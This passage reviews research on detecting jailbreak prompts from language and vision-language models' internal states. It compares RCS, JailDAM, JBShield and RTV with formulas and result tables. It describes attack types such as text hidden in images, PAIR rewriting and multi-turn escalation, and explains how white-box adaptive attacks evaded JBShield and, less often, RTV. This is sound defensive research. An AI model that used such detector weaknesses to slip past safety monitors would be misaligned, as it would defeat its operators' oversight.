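To choose the layer, Hua and colleagues used 100 pairs of almost identically worded prompts, each with one harmless and one malicious version. For every layer, they measured the width of the gap between the two groups, how compact the groups were, and how far apart their means were relative to their spread. The middle layers of LLaVA-1.6 scored best, with layers 14 to 16 of 32 scoring highest. These scores had correlations above 0.8 with the later performance of detectors built on each layer.

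Averaging the states of all tokens instead of using the last token's state lowered the AUC on LLaVA from 0.986 to 0.738 by diluting the signal.

The projection is necessary because a covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the researchers had only 2,000 training examples. With 256 dimensions there are 32,896. Training the projection pulls examples from the same dataset together, pushes different datasets apart, and adds a penalty until the harmless and malicious means are at least $m$ apart:

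$$\max\bigl(0,\;m-\|\mu_{\text{harmless}}-\mu_{\text{malicious}}\|_2\bigr)$$

Without the projection, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 79.1% on LLaVA. On InternVL3, another VLM, it fell from 88.7% to 50.6%, which is no better than guessing.

Even 256 dimensions are too many for the smallest dataset, which has 150 examples. In at least 107 directions these examples show no variation at all, and the Mahalanobis distance would have to divide by zero. RCS therefore shrinks the measured covariance towards an equal spread in all directions:

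$$\hat\Sigma=(1-\lambda)\,\Sigma+\lambda\,\frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Here $\text{tr}(\Sigma)/d$ is the average variance over the $d$ dimensions, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If two directions have measured variances of 4 and 0, their average is 2, and with $\lambda=0.1$ the variances become 3.8 and 0.2. The second direction still has a much smaller variance than the first, but a tiny displacement along it no longer produces an infinite distance.

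The final score is

$$s(x)=\min_{b}D_b(z)-\min_{m}D_m(z)$$

where $b$ runs over the harmless datasets and $m$ over the malicious ones. An input at a distance of 5 from the nearest harmless dataset and 3 from the nearest malicious one scores 2. Hua and colleagues present this as an approximation of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the input is under each distribution. No other test catches more attacks at the same rate of false alarms.

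The approximation can misjudge an input because it ignores how concentrated each distribution is. In one dimension, if the harmless data has a standard deviation of 4 and the malicious data has a standard deviation of 1, an input that lies 1 away from both means has Mahalanobis distances of 0.25 and 1. It scores −0.75 and looks harmless, yet the malicious distribution is about 2.5 times as dense at that point. Tuning the threshold corrects only part of this error.

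### The nearest-neighbour version

The Mahalanobis version assumes that each dataset forms roughly one bell-shaped cloud. A second version of RCS drops this assumption and compares the input with stored examples. After scaling all projected vectors to length 1, it computes

$$s(x)=\|z-z_{(50)}^{\text{harmless}}\|_2-\|z-z_{(50)}^{\text{malicious}}\|_2$$

where $z_{(50)}$ is the 50th nearest example of each kind. If the 50th nearest malicious example is close, the input lies in a region with many malicious examples. A few mislabelled ones can't decide the outcome. Results hardly changed for values above 50.

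The nearest-neighbour version added only 4.0% to the time LLaVA needs to process an input, and the Mahalanobis version added 5.5%. An operator can stop a flagged request before the model generates anything. However, both versions need access to the model's internal states, so a company can't use them with a VLM that is available only through an API.

### Attacks that were absent from training

Hua and colleagues trained RCS on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious inputs, some with images and some without. The malicious ones included two of the three attack types in JailBreakV-28K. The third type, which hides a request as text in a picture, appeared only in the test. The other test inputs came from sources not used in training. They included images with adversarial perturbations, photographs taken by blind people and paired with questions about them, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

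Among the baselines, HiddenDetect compares internal states with a stored pattern of refusal, GradSafe compares gradients with those of known unsafe prompts, and JailGuard alters the input several times and checks whether the model's replies diverge. JailDAM, also a baseline, uses CLIP embeddings and is described below. The table shows results on LLaVA-1.6 with 7 billion parameters. The RCS results are averages over 20 training runs at layer 16.

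| Detector | Malicious inputs caught (%) | Harmless inputs flagged (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 96.9 | 64.9 | 0.754 |
| JailGuard | 86.0 | 35.3 | 0.778 |
| JailDAM | 70.6 | 27.1 | 0.789 |
| HiddenDetect | 79.9 | 16.8 | 0.901 |
| RCS, nearest neighbours | 94.1 | 10.1 | 0.977 |
| RCS, Mahalanobis | 97.2 | 15.2 | 0.986 |

The ranking was similar on two other VLMs. The Mahalanobis version reached an AUC of 0.981 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.962 on InternVL3, while the best baselines reached 0.799 and 0.802. These scores combine all the test sources, so they don't separately measure how well RCS handled the reserved attack type, which supplied only 150 of the 900 malicious inputs listed.

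The AUC also makes the detector look better than its actual decisions do. If one input in a thousand is an attack, the nearest-neighbour version would wrongly flag about 107 harmless inputs for every attack it caught. On Qwen2.5-VL, the Mahalanobis version flagged about a quarter of the harmless inputs. Hua and colleagues reply that an operator can choose a stricter threshold that flags fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. But they had tuned their threshold on examples set aside from the training data, and harmless inputs from new sources evidently scored higher than those examples. A threshold chosen to flag 1% of familiar harmless inputs may therefore flag a much larger share of those from new sources.

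The share of harmless inputs that the Mahalanobis version flagged on LLaVA also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points and a best result of 2.8%. The researchers attribute the variation to the projection, which has about a million parameters but was trained on only 2,000 examples, and they expect more data to help.

### Why unfamiliar harmless inputs are the hardest test

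Malicious examples are often scarce, so some detectors, such as the hyperbolic detector HyPE, learn only from harmless ones. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for VLMs. It uses GPT-4o to turn written content policies into 40 short concepts for each category of harm, then embeds them with CLIP. For each input, it computes how strongly the text and the image match each concept, giving a list of scores $Z$. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns to reproduce these lists for harmless inputs. The risk score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between $Z$ and the autoencoder's output.

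JailDAM stores unsafe concepts, but its autoencoder is trained without malicious inputs, so a high reconstruction error means only that an input's pattern of matches to those concepts is unlike the patterns in training. JailDAM also updates its list of concepts while in use, replacing the least used one with whatever the stored concepts fail to explain in a new input. This raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.11 on three collections of attacks. But nobody reviews the replacements, so a run of unusual inputs could gradually change what the detector responds to.

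In their main results, Nian and colleagues report AUCs of about 0.95 to 0.96 on these collections, with all the harmless inputs taken from a single collection, MM-Vet. Hua and colleagues repeated this set-up using the plain Mahalanobis distance between LLaVA's internal states and those for harmless examples. They used no malicious data and no projection, and got an overall AUC of 0.994. The test was apparently easy, because MM-Vet and the attacks form clearly separate groups.

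They then trained JailDAM on MM-Vet again and added two kinds of harmless input it had not seen, namely questions about medical images and plain text instructions. The AUC fell from 0.913 to 0.706. Precision fell from 94.9% to 56.9%, although part of that decline would occur in any test with more harmless inputs. The average reconstruction error shows what went wrong:

| Inputs | Average error |
|---|---|
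| Familiar harmless (MM-Vet) | 0.099 |
| Malicious | 0.158 |
| Unfamiliar harmless (medical) | 0.166 |

JailDAM gave questions about medical images slightly higher suspicion scores, on average, than attacks, and changing the threshold can't fix that. A test can't reveal this problem if all its harmless inputs come from the training collection, because then every unfamiliar input is also malicious. Testing with harmless inputs from a new source shows whether high scores reflect malice or just unfamiliarity.

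Comparing an input with both sides can help, as these invented distances show:

| Input | To harmless data | To malicious data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar question | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| Medical question | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Attack | 8 | 3 | +5 |

A detector that uses only the distance to harmless data gives the medical question and the attack the same score, while the difference between the distances to harmless and unsafe data separates them. But the medical question is far from both sets of data, so a small change in either distance could reverse the decision.

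Hua and colleagues tested the idea on JailDAM by training a second autoencoder on malicious inputs and subtracting its error. The AUC on their main test rose from 0.789 to 0.915. At the thresholds they used, the share of attacks caught rose from 70.6% to 93.4%, while the share of harmless inputs flagged fell only from 27.1% to 24.4%. The second autoencoder therefore mainly helped catch attacks, although the original complaint was over-flagging. False alarms fell further, to between 10% and 15%, with the full RCS method, which uses LLaVA's internal states. The main test didn't include medical images, so it is unclear how RCS would score them.

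Malicious examples help only if new attacks resemble them. Another experiment used conversations that start harmlessly and become malicious over several turns. Without any in its training data, RCS was right in only 11.2% of cases. With five to ten examples, it improved greatly and stayed reliable on the original data. Ten examples are too few to include the 50th nearest one, which the nearest-neighbour version uses, so the improvement there presumably came from retraining the projection or the threshold. An operator can therefore adapt RCS quickly to a new kind of attack, but has to discover the attack by other means first.

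### When the attacker knows the defence

Hua and colleagues didn't test RCS against an attacker who knew its layer, projection and distributions. The perturbed images in their test came from an existing attack on VLMs that was not designed to lower the RCS score. A related detector, JBShield (2025), has been tested against an attacker who knew the defence. It compares a language model's internal states with two learned directions, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaks, and flags a prompt if both match. In *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), which used the text-only model Llama-3-8B, roughly half of the attack prompts evaded the detector and produced harmful answers, although JBShield's developers had reported a success rate of zero for attacks adapted to it.

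Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). Earlier research had found that a language model's tendency to refuse depends largely on a single direction in its internal states. RTV estimates this direction at each layer $l$ by subtracting the average state for harmless prompts from the average for openly harmful ones. It then computes the cosine between the direction $r_l$ and the state $h_{l,p}$ at token position $p$:

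$$F_{l,p}=\cos(r_l,\,h_{l,p})$$

RTV does this for the last five tokens at each of layers 18, 25 and 32, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. JBShield reads each of its two directions at one layer and only at the last token.

The detector fits a mean and a shrunken covariance to the 15 numbers for 100 harmless prompts, and does the same for 100 openly harmful ones. If $D_+$ and $D_-$ are the Mahalanobis distances to these two groups, the rule is

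$$\text{flag if}\quad \min(D_+,\,D_-)>t$$

with $t$ set so that about 5% of the prompts used for calibration exceed it. RTV therefore lets openly harmful prompts through, on the assumption that the model will refuse them by itself. It looks for prompts that resemble neither group, which is how jailbreaks appeared in the researchers' measurements, and it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

RTV caught all 164 of the prompts made to defeat JBShield, with an AUC of 0.995. With a threshold that flagged only 1% of ordinary prompts, it caught 81.1% of the 164. On nine existing attacks, with 50 prompts each, RTV caught every prompt from five and 96% from a sixth, but only 88%, 72% and 58% from the other three. JBShield did better on those three, with 98%, 97% and 77%, after learning from 30 examples of each attack. RTV's lowest rate, 58%, was on PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a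 request in fluent prose. Such prompts lie close to harmless ones in RTV's 15 numbers, so a distance-based detector has difficulty telling them apart.

In the most important test, the attacker had white-box access to RTV, including its means, covariances and threshold. The attacker could add text to a harmful request and had up to 600 rounds to improve it. Two versions of this attack succeeded on 4% and 7% of the prompts. The stronger one needed 13 times as many rounds on average as the attack on JBShield. Derya and Sunar attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's goals. Stopping the model from refusing changes its internal states along the same direction that RTV checks, and a prompt that looks harmless in all 15 numbers usually still leads to a refusal.

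This is much better evidence than a test on existing attacks, but it doesn't guarantee robustness. If each version was tried on 100 prompts, as the totals suggest, a measured 7% is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 14%. The average attempt lasted 515 rounds, so many probably stopped at the limit and might have succeeded with more rounds. The researchers also cite work by Bailey and colleagues, who bypassed detectors that apply the Mahalanobis distance directly to a model's internal states. RCS applies a similar measure after its projection. Bailey and colleagues' attack had to change the model's input vectors gradually, which is closer to altering pixels than to typing a prompt. RCS may therefore be more exposed than a text-only detector unless the VLM has a robust image encoder.

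RTV also has to pass the test that JailDAM failed, because an unfamiliar harmless prompt may resemble neither of RTV's two groups, and RTV would then flag it. Derya and Sunar found that RTV flagged 7% of 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca, which they had also used for calibration. They report no false-alarm rate for harmless prompts from another source, and they tested only one model.
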